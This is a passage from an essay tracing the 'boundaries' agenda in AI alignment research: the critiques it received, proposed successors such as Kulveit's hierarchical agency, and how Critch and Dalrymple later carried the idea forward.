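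Few others examined the agenda closely enough to reject it. The 2024 survey listed no critiques of boundaries, but four of natural abstractions and eight of shard theory. It did not include Demski's grasshopper post, which Demski had partly withdrawn. Most of the other serious objections were in comment threads, where someone surveying the field for an hour would probably miss them. The objections show that an intact boundary isn't enough for safety, but Dalrymple had accepted this from the start.

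The other reading is that the idea survived under different names, of which hierarchical agency is the best candidate. Kulveit and his colleagues want formal models of agents made up of smaller agents, such as a company and its people, to specify which relations between a whole and its parts are desirable. For instance, they want to know how to keep the human-friendly parts of a larger system from being wiped out. The survey lists Michael Levin, whose research on gap junctions had influenced Encultured AI, among the people connected with this work.

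Kulveit's November 2024 post on the subject carries Chipmonk's tag and has more than twice as many points as any post by Lakin. But Kulveit's work developed alongside Critch's, not from it, and both drew on some of the same biology. Kulveit helped announce his research group on 4 June 2022, seven weeks before Critch's first post.

One post with the boundaries tag comes from researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, who use causal diagrams to study agents. Critch also built his definition from causal diagrams. But the researchers' original purpose was to design environments in which an AI has no incentive to work against people, which doesn't require finding the edge of a living system.

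When Critch's idea continued under another name, it was mostly in his own work and Dalrymple's. Critch built it into his 2026 definition of stealing, and his work on healthcare raises the question of consent again. Dalrymple kept the aim of a short list of forbidden harms but left specialists to define each one. Neither of them kept the idea of infiltration, so the part of the agenda most distinctive to Critch has the fewest successors.
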